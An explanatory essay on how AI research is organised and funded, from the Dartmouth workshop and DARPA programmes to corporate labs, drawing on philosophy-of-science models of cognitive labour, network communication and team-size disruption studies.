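# How AI research is organised: lone researchers, coordinated programmes and corporate labs

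## Four ways of organising AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that learn, reason, use language and solve problems, abilities that people associate with human intelligence. Since the field got its name in the mid-1950s, people have organised this research in four broad ways. An independent researcher works without an employer or programme that sets the direction and supplies the money and machines. A university group chooses a problem and applies for grants to work on it. In a coordinated programme, many groups share one goal and one budget, usually funded by a state, and agree on how to divide the tasks. A corporate lab belongs to a company or operates as one. Its managers choose the direction, and the company owns the results.

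| Arrangement | Who picks the problem | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | The researcher | Savings, a day job, donors, small grants | The researcher | Nobody has to; readers and reviewers may |
| University group on grants | The group, if a panel of peers approves | Mostly public agencies and foundations | Usually the university, though the papers are public | Peers, before the grant and again at publication |
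| Coordinated programme | The programme's managers | Usually a state | Depends on the contract | The managers, through reports, visits and tests |
| Corporate lab | The company's managers | The company and its investors | The company | Colleagues; outsiders only where the company lets them |

The difference between a grant and a programme is the least obvious of these, since the same government may pay for both. Piore, Colatat and Reynolds (2015), in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, examined it by comparing the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic science, with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They interviewed 22 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), along with current and former agency staff. The NSF stays close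 to the standard model of peer review. It invites proposals from a discipline, a panel from that discipline ranks them, and the agency funds them in order until the money runs out. Researchers then file reports, but nobody tries hard to hold them to the original proposal.

At DARPA, a programme manager arrives with a specific technical idea, often spends a year or more reading and talking to people about it, writes a plan, and invites bids for its parts. Outside experts comment on the bids, but the manager alone decides. Contracts usually include performance requirements, and the manager can revise or cancel a contract as results come in. Contractors must attend regular meetings, report their own progress and comment on everyone else's. The manager therefore checks the work until it ends, unlike a grant panel, which does most of its checking before the work starts.

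It is hard to tell whether the second method makes researchers more productive, even where records exist. In MIT's figures for 1997 to 2008, DARPA spent about $7.1 million per patent and the NSF about $6.5 million. About 13 per cent of DARPA awards led to a patent, against 3 per cent of NSF awards, but DARPA's average award was nearly four times as large. Patents are a crude measure of research, and one that DARPA itself rejects. The figures also cover only MIT, which is an unusual university.

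Researchers' careers also span the table's categories. The MIT researchers whom Piore and colleagues interviewed had all worked on DARPA projects and had all taken money from other funders, nearly always including the NSF. A company that one person founds to pursue one idea may resemble an independent researcher more than a large corporate lab.

### From Dartmouth to the corporate labs

Histories of AI usually begin with a summer workshop in 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a young mathematician there, planned it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of the computer company IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), the four proposed a two-month study by ten people. They listed seven problem areas, including language, networks of artificial neurons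 and machines that improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one problem if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer.

There was "no real joint work" at the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). By his account, the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, and by the time the money arrived in December, most of the invited scientists had made other summer plans. Some never came, and most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. Those already working on AI mainly continued their existing work. He thought the workshop mattered anyway because it gave the subject a name and a declared goal, which two years later helped him and Minsky win support for an AI laboratory at MIT.

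A foundation grant to a loose group of individuals funded the field's founding event, which staff from two corporate labs attended. The companies did not sustain their involvement. IBM's staff produced some of the best early programs, but around 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI.

The American military took over as the main funder. In the 1950s it already provided about 80 per cent of federal research and development money, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, with MIT and Stanford receiving a disproportionate part. In 1962 DARPA, then called ARPA, opened an office for information processing, which concentrated its AI money on a few centres. The first were MIT and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, followed by Stanford and then the nearby Stanford Research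 Institute.

This was state funding on a large scale, but for its first decade or so it was hardly a coordinated programme in the sense of the table, because researchers largely chose what to work on. An MIT project on shared computers spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI research "with few specific objectives", according to the National Research Council. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project, describe how an ARPA official might call a researcher and ask if he or she would be interested in a project.

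That freedom began to shrink in 1969. ARPA's information-processing office gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which brought more demands for interim reports and tangible results. That year Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of direct and apparent use to the military. The large state programmes of the 1980s, such as DARPA's Strategic Computing Program of 1983, went further by tying research to particular military machines.

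*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) recounts that by the 1990s companies associated AI with overhype and underachievement. Much of the field was by then solving one kind of problem at a time, but a few people still wanted to pursue the original goal, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes several researchers who had reached this view independently by 2001 and joined forces to write a book. In 2002 three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, chose "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for its title. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the term to 1997, so they may have reinvented it. Others came from outside the academic field. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot hand-held computer, announced a company that would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Skeptic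 magazine responded that many people were already modelling the brain.

Nobody kept a register of such efforts. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first systematic count of projects aiming at AGI from the standpoint of risk and policy. It found 45, most of them academic or corporate. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and found many that the first had missed. It describes its own total as a lower bound too, because the search could find only what projects had published openly.

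By then the centre of the field had moved to industry. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest using deep learning, a method that trains large networks of simple, adjustable units on examples. Google hired all three the following year. Other companies competed for the same small pool of specialists, and by 2020 nearly 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI were going into industry, up from 21 per cent in 2004, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Legg had entered industry by co-founding the London company DeepMind in 2010, which Google bought in 2014.

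### Compute, weights and closed research

In corporate AI today, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run models. It is expensive, which is the main reason some kinds of AI research now require more than a good idea and basic equipment.

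A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. A model loses the label when better ones overtake it.

A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer may still withhold the training data and methods. Outsiders can then use, probe and adapt the model, but may be unable to rebuild it from scratch or find out which other approaches the developer tried and dropped.

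In closed research, an organisation keeps its methods, data and negative results to itself, even if it sells a product based on the work. Millions of people have used ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-generating system, but Brookings points out that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft closely guard its training data and processes. Customers can see what the system does, which is useful evidence, but they cannot see how much compute it took or what failed during development, which a forecaster would also want to know.

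### Pace and predictability

People who worry about the speed of AI and people who worry about surprises from AI have different concerns, though they often talk as if they shared one. The first concern is pace, which is how fast measured AI capability rises. The second is predictability, which is how closely forecasts made with the information available at the time match what then happens. A field can be high in one and low in the other.

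Computer hardware is the standard example of fast, predictable progress. A history of AI titled *2006* (2007) estimates that in the 1990s and 2000s hardware became roughly 1,000 times faster per euro each decade, or about twice as fast every year. Few technologies have ever improved so quickly, but the trend was regular enough to extrapolate as a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recalls the "hardware parity" arguments of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who held that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the theoretical computing capacity of the brain. Their forecast of computing capacity rests on a measured trend, but their forecast of human-level AI also assumes that hardware is the only thing missing, which no trend line can establish. People can therefore forecast an input to research very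 well and still forecast its output poorly.

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's information-processing office, wanted a speech recognition system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years, which funded five main groups, but the agency then ended the programme after a dispute over whether the best system had met the target. Most of the researchers had tried to give their machines knowledge of grammar, context and what the speaker might mean. Two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, relied instead on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another. At IBM in the later 1970s, their program still needed about an hour to decode a single sentence. In 1997, 26 years after Roberts set his goal, their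 own company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program for natural speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

The National Research Council's conclusion that the success of methods from outside mainstream AI "could not have been predicted" seems a little too strong. By the Council's own account, the Bakers' approach soon began to outperform its rivals, so someone who followed the results at Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1970s had better grounds for a forecast than someone who read only the programme's official aims. How predictable a field is depends partly on who sees the intermediate results.

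People disagree about whether agreement on a goal, collaboration and dedicated money explain why some sciences advance faster than others. McCarthy doubted it, at least for AI. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he told a meeting of senior AI researchers that human-level AI was more likely to come from individual basic research than from programmes recommended by committees, and that no committee had suggested any topic he had worked on. He wanted fellowships for young researchers instead, and estimated that one in twenty would make a breakthrough. By contrast, the National Research Council credits DARPA's long and generous funding with making AI a discipline.

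These views conflict less than they seem to. McCarthy objected to committees choosing the problems but said nothing there against state funding, and his own laboratory at Stanford grew on DARPA money. Any answer has to separate who chooses the problems from who funds the work. It also has to allow for the possibility that money and agreement arrive because a science is already advancing, rather than causing it to advance.

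The other question is how corporate secrecy affects the pace and predictability of AI research. Secrecy could slow progress, because researchers who cannot read each other's results may repeat each other's mistakes. It could also speed progress up, because a company may spend far more on research if it can keep the results to itself. Secrecy could make progress harder for outsiders to predict, since they have to guess from a lab's products while insiders see the intermediate results. How much this matters depends on how much information still leaks out and whether seeing those results helps insiders make better forecasts.

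## How researchers who disagree divide their effort

Researchers who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it. If no manager assigns them to methods, each has to choose one. A community can do badly when its members all follow the obvious rule of picking whichever method looks most likely to work, and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models to find out when this happens.

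### Why a community should hedge its bets

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to know the structure of one molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. If only model-building would reveal this molecule's structure, the community never finds it because nobody tried that method, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

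Kitcher gives each method a return function, the probability that the method will produce the answer if a given number of people work on it. This probability starts at zero and rises with each extra person towards a ceiling, which is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour. In his simplest version, the first few people raise the probability the most.

Suppose ten researchers can each choose between two methods. With n people working on it, the stronger method succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each new person halves the gap between that probability and its limit of 0.6. The weaker method succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), where n is the number of people working on that method. The community needs only one success. If the methods succeed or fail independently, its chance is the sum of the two probabilities minus their product.

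| People on the stronger method | People on the weaker method | Stronger method succeeds | Weaker method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.599 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.150 | 0.659 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.225 | 0.688 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.595 | 0.263 | 0.702 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.591 | 0.281 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.703 |

The tenth person on the stronger method adds only about 0.06 percentage points to the community's chance of success, because nine people have already done nearly all that labour can do there. If the same person works alone on the weaker method, the community gains about 6 points. The best split is six on the stronger method and four on the weaker, but five and five or seven and three are almost as good. The size of the community matters more than the exact split. Two researchers should both take the stronger method, which gives them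 a 45% chance of success, compared with about 41% if they work on one each. With three or more, at least one should try the weaker method.

Kitcher's own algebra assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of people on the stronger method is then (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, and k measures how quickly adding researchers raises a method's chance of success towards its ceiling. In the example, k is ln 2 (about 0.69) and the formula gives 5.5, so a six-four split does as well as a five-five split. Dividing the researchers is better than putting everyone on the stronger method when the community is large, k is high, or the ceilings are close together.

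He also tried a return function in which a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of people. If it takes s people to exhaust a method, n people achieve a fraction 3(n/s)² − 2(n/s)³ of its maximum. A tenth of the necessary people achieve less than 3 per cent of the maximum, and half of them achieve half. Everybody should join the stronger method when exhausting a method would take the entire community or more, but the community should split when it takes less than half, because it can then exhaust both. This version is probably closer to AI methods that show little until someone trains a large model.

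### Ambition as a substitute for a manager

Kitcher argues that a community could reach a good split without a manager because researchers want prizes. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful method has the same chance of winning it. In the example above, a researcher who shares the stronger method with nine others has a 6 per cent chance of the prize, but would have a 15 per cent chance alone on the weaker one. Researchers therefore switch until seven are on the stronger method and three on the weaker, when nobody gains by switching again. The community's chance of finding the answer is then 0.702, almost the best available, although nobody was trying to help the community.

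Ambition works less well at spreading researchers across methods when each method needs a critical mass. Suppose a hundred researchers all use the stronger method, and each method needs forty people to reach its full chance of success. Each researcher has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize, but anyone who switched alone would have only about 0.06 per cent, so nobody switches. A laboratory head who moves twenty people together gives each of them a 0.75 per cent chance and raises the community's chance of success from 60 to 66 per cent. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy can make a field more flexible, because a laboratory head can move enough people at once to give a neglected method a fair trial.

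In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) applied similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the runners-up were. He explains this seemingly unfair custom as a way of distributing resources among research programmes so that society benefits most. It suits cases where a second success adds little to the first. That is true of most discoveries but less true of products, since a second company with an equally good product gives customers a choice.

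Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that the same custom of crediting whoever is first discourages people from repeating the work, and that Kitcher and Strevens take for granted that findings will hold up when someone does. In Kitcher's model, everyone can recognise a correct answer as soon as it appears. A field with weaker checks may instead reward the first plausible claim, which draws people towards methods that produce claims quickly.

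The researchers in Kitcher's model also have to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many colleagues are working on it. Kitcher replied to this objection that scientists do have an everyday sense of when a method is overcrowded, which the exact probabilities only idealise. Michael Weisberg, who has criticised the Kitcher and Strevens models with Ryan Muldoon, prefers to drop the assumption. In *Division of Cognitive Labor* he describes a landscape in which every point is a research approach with its own payoff, and scientists discover its shape only by exploring it. This seems a better picture of early AI, when nobody could have put a number on how well any method could eventually perform.

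### How much researchers should hear from each other

In the models above, researchers know everything they need from the start. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman examined what happens when they learn from their own and their colleagues' results. He begins with four medical researchers who can work on either an old treatment they understand well or a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

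Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both optimists get mildly discouraging results. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of two is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. When all four share their data, even the strongest optimist's confidence that the new treatment is better falls from 0.66 to about 0.46. Nobody tests it again, and since work on the old treatment yields no information about the new one, nobody finds the mistake. If the strongest optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

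Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, every researcher uses the treatment they prefer, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and revises the probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. He compared a ring, in which each person hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, in which one central person also exchanges results with everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest.

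He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he simulated every possible network of three to six people. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people switched treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable one. If only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. Sparse connections keep unlucky results from spreading through the whole community before better data arrive.

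Research on stomach ulcers is a standard example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist called Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach after studying biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Few researchers looked for bacteria over the next two decades or so, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that one species causes most ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Palmer's study may explain only part of the neglect, because medical literature from before 1954 suggests that most doctors had already given up on bacteria.

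Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers he chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). In Zollman's runs, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the complete network 99.12 per cent of the time. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

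Limited communication therefore helps only when learning is hard, which in these models means few researchers, little data in each round and methods of nearly equal merit. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that it is the best remedy, because good data are most valuable in these cases. A field can instead encourage some people to keep testing an unpopular method, or demand more evidence before anyone drops it. Zollman showed in a 2010 version of the model that strong initial opinions among researchers protect a community in much the same way. But combining strong initial opinions with limited communication does harm, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

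Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment with real groups that gives some support to a middle course. People who could always see each other's answers to a puzzle explored too few possibilities, although everyone benefited when somebody found a good one. Those who saw them only every third round explored on their own and still copied good solutions. This suggests that the timing of communication matters as well as the amount, but an experiment on a puzzle cannot settle how a science should communicate.

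### The perceptron controversy

In AI, most of the field dropped artificial neural networks and later took them up again. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt promoted an early one, the perceptron. Its simplest form multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The main alternative was symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a machine to reason with.

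In 1969 Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what such machines can compute. For example, a simple perceptron cannot output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no when both or neither are on. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the machine to output yes when only that input is on. The threshold must be at least zero for it to output no when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer of units between the inputs and the output can solve the problem, but at the time researchers had no good general way to train one.

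Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the usual history, in which the proofs in *Perceptrons* showed that neural networks could go no further and the field rationally moved on. He argues that researchers could reasonably read the evidence in more than one way, and that one reading became official because symbolic AI was by then an established institution with its own authorities and its own system for distributing resources. He adds that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. His earlier account, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), describes the end of the dispute separately for Bernard Widrow's group, the Stanford Research Institute group and Rosenblatt's group, and *Perceptrons* is unlikely to have ended the work of all three in the same way.

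Papert did not accept the popular history either. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, available on the website Daily Papert, he admits that he is not a neutral observer and complains that the popular history gives him a role in a fairy tale about two rival sister sciences.

The early field fits Zollman's conditions quite well. It had few researchers and small, slow computers, and nobody could easily tell which approach was better. A discouraging result could then put people off a method and stop them gathering the evidence that might have changed their minds. But Kitcher's and Zollman's models assume that anyone may take up any method, which leaves out the dependence on funding that Olazaran puts at the centre. An AI group that lost its funding in the 1960s could not go on testing its method, however stubborn it was. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more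 generally that institutions inside and outside science, as well as individual ambition, shape how researchers divide their effort.

Some researchers found the means to continue, and neural networks survived as a minority approach. By the late 1980s, back-propagation had made it practical to train networks with several layers. The method works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly.

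Whether neglecting neural networks set AI back twenty years depends on what extra researchers could have achieved in the 1970s. Sara Hooker has argued that the method's success in the 2010s owed much to hardware that could do many calculations in parallel. If she is right, ten times as many researchers might have achieved little more before such hardware existed. But they might have found better training methods sooner, since that does not require especially fast machines. The neglect was probably a mistake, because the field gave up an inexpensive hedge against its other methods failing, but nobody knows how many years of progress it lost.

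### One goal or many

Everyone in Kitcher's story wants the structure of the same molecule, but AI researchers have different goals, and some think they should stop acting as if they shared one. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to making artificial general intelligence the aim of the whole field. They want the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals, with computing resources spread more evenly among them.

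Their first complaint is that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a system that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In late 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define it as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two researchers can both say they are working towards AGI and disagree about what would count as success, and the shared term makes the disagreement harder to notice.

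Vagueness also damages experiments. If nobody has said what "general" means, almost any good result can pass for progress towards generality, and no result clearly counts against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call postponing such decisions "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that somebody has to repair later. They add that a research goal may win out for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as money, fashion or available hardware. Their example is neural networks, which were long neglected while industry invested heavily in expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules).

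Other complaints concern who sets the goal. A definition of intelligence contains judgments about which abilities matter, but researchers may present those judgments as purely technical. Current work on AGI also relies on huge amounts of compute, so the goal gives more influence to the few companies that can afford it and less to other disciplines and the people the systems affect.

The best reply is that the field needs a better definition of AGI, not a different goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal by Morris and others to define levels of general AI, like the levels of automation for cars. They concede that such efforts might avoid some of the problems, and they cannot rule out success. But they object that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the term now carries so much hype that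 careful definitions will not fix it. They allow that strong consensus on goals may be crucial for other problems, such as climate change.

Part of this dispute comes from confusing goals with methods. The evidence that a community benefits from diversity comes largely from models in which everyone is trying to solve the same problem by different methods, so it supports diversity of methods much more than diversity of goals. A single goal might even help, because it lets researchers compare methods. But they have to be able to tell when they have reached it, as Kitcher's chemists could with a correct structure, and present definitions of AGI don't allow that. This seems to me the paper's strongest point, though it is an argument against vague goals more than against shared ones.

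A declared goal can also be useful without guiding anyone's research, as McCarthy found after the Dartmouth workshop. "AGI" may be much more useful for attracting money than for deciding what research to do next.

### When diversity becomes fragmentation

The surveys of 2017 and 2020 counted the projects that aim at general intelligence, but the counts do not show how well the field has divided its effort among methods. If all the projects had used the same method, they would have amounted to one bet in Kitcher's sense, while projects that each used a different method and a different measure of success could not have learned much from one another.

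Diversity is useful to a field when groups try different methods but can compare their results and change course. The field is fragmented when they share no tests and cannot learn from each other's failures. Zollman's model illustrates the difference. His sparse networks are slow, but every researcher is connected to every other, directly or through others, so a good result eventually reaches everyone. He recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected. His researchers also all measure success on the same scale, and without that their connections would be of little use.

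Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that mechanisms that keep people on different methods can do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful one. Diversity of methods needs to be transient, so that people persist with an unpopular method long enough to test it properly but stop if it fails.

Shared tests make it easier to decide when that point has come. In the 2012 image-recognition contest, a minority method achieved a result that its critics could not easily explain away, because everyone had taken the same test. A common target is not always enough. ARPA's speech programme had one, but a dispute still ended it.

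Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems, can also reduce the diversity of research they were meant to help people judge if everyone optimises for the same one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. Scores can rise because test questions have leaked into the training data or because developers have tuned a system to the test, and neither makes the system more useful. They are wary even of ARC, François Chollet's set of puzzles, which is partly an effort to counter the sameness of current research, because researchers began chasing high scores on it too.

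Researchers are less likely to share failures than successes. Because credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, a group that spends three years finding that a method does not work gets none, and has little reason to write up the attempt carefully. Another group may then repeat it. Zollman's simulations assume that disappointing results spread between connected researchers as easily as encouraging ones, which is optimistic for any field in which careers depend on success.

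## What lone researchers and small groups achieve, and on what money

Someone who keeps working on an unpopular method needs an income for as long as the work takes. AI research also requires compute, data, critics who can find mistakes, and readers who will use the results. A corporate lab supplies most of these to its staff, but an independent researcher has to find each one separately.

A lone researcher's savings run out, a day job takes up most of the week, and donors may lose interest before a slow idea works. University researchers have salaries but need grants to pay for students and equipment, and reviewers often want preliminary results before they fund the work that would produce them. Anyone can rent compute by the hour, though universities have far less of it than the large AI companies. An individual may be able to afford to run an experiment once but not to repeat it to check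 whether the result was luck. Small groups also tend to rely on data that others collected and released, and some volunteer and public projects pool machines and data.

Anyone can get criticism by submitting a paper to an AI conference, but the reviews are unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A researcher at a company can also get criticism from colleagues who know the subject.

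A good paper by an unknown author also now competes with over three times as many papers for the same readers as it would have in 2021. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 12,520 papers from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025 in the AI category of a large preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. They also found that universities and companies write papers together less often than they would if authors mixed at random, so an academic group cannot count on a corporate partner to make up for what it lacks.

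### Do small teams do different work?

Small groups might still be worth funding if they produce a kind of research that large ones don't. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans looked for such a difference in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that Nature published in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

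Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it changed a field's direction or extended what the field already knew. Wu and colleagues therefore used the disruption index, which depends on whether later authors still cite a paper's own sources:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index, D, runs from −1, when all of these later papers cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when they all cite only the paper. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite it together with a reference and 60 cite only the references, D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2.

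Wu and colleagues found that larger teams got slightly more citations but scored lower on disruption. As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results.

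People choose different team sizes for different problems (nobody runs a massive physics experiment alone), so part of this gap comes from the problems rather than from team size. But when Wu and colleagues compared papers the same person wrote in teams of different sizes, and controlled for subject, nearly two thirds of the gap remained.

The finding may not apply to AI. The data on papers covered only journals, and computer scientists publish many of their main results at conferences. Computing and engineering were also the only consistent exceptions to the pattern.

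### A dispute about the index

The number of references in a paper affects its index even when its influence stays the same. Suppose the paper in the example above had cited one more well-known study. Of the 30 later papers that cite the paper but none of its original references, 10 also cite this study, and another 100 papers cite the study but not the paper. F falls to 20, B rises to 20 and R rises to 160, so D drops from 0.2 to zero.

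Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams score higher on the disruption index mostly because they cite fewer references. In about 47 million papers, the average index fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references and levelled off near zero after about 30. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the index rose with team size.

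They also proposed a new measure, which calculates the index separately for each reference and averages the results. This measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To check it, they compared papers that had won a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or one of four other honours with ordinary papers. The new measure ranked a randomly chosen honoured paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the honour, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for the original index.

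Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, replied with two colleagues the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). The reply uses the example of a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms in some gases at extremely low temperatures. The 1995 paper reported a much larger condensate in sodium, produced just after another group had made one in rubidium. The sodium work contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it built on the rubidium result. The original index gives the 1995 paper a score of −0.55, while the new measure gives it +0.61.

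Scores on the new measure are high because most references have few citations. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the paper cannot score below 0.8 against that reference, even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. A long list of rarely cited references therefore pulls the average towards 1. The measure partly reflects how much more often a paper is cited than its sources, which may be one reason it identifies prizewinners so well. It may also favour large teams, since they get more citations.

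Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references. Papers by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to fall in the lowest 5 per cent on the original index. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas, but it does not test whether small teams produce more of the highly disruptive papers.

The small-team advantage appears to depend on a measure that specialists dispute. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes research more disruptive. They found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers, which favours teams over lone researchers, although six people are still a small group next to a corporate lab.

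### Funding that tolerates failure

Wu and colleagues also found, in a less noticed result, that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government funders, small teams scored no higher on disruption than large ones. This may be because cautious reviewers choose safe projects, applicants propose what they expect reviewers to like, or groups feel bound to a plan they have promised. This result too relies on the disputed index, but a study that does not use the index also found that the terms of funding matter.

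*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so scientists can drop an experiment that isn't working. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of money while looking for another funder. A typical grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, lasts three to five years and pays for a defined project, and renewal depends heavily on results.

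The HHMI picks scientists who are already successful, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and adjusted for remaining differences between the groups. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent.

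HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. This may largely be because they published more papers of every kind, though Azoulay and colleagues take it as a sign of riskier research. The keywords on the scientists' papers are better evidence of a change of direction, because they became more novel and moved further from the scientists' earlier subjects.

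HHMI scientists may also have had more money, and the prestige of the appointment could have brought them citations and talented students. The study cannot fully separate the effects of these advantages from those of the long, forgiving contract. Its subjects had university posts and typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, so the results are more useful for deciding how to fund scientists with a track record than for choosing among unknown researchers.

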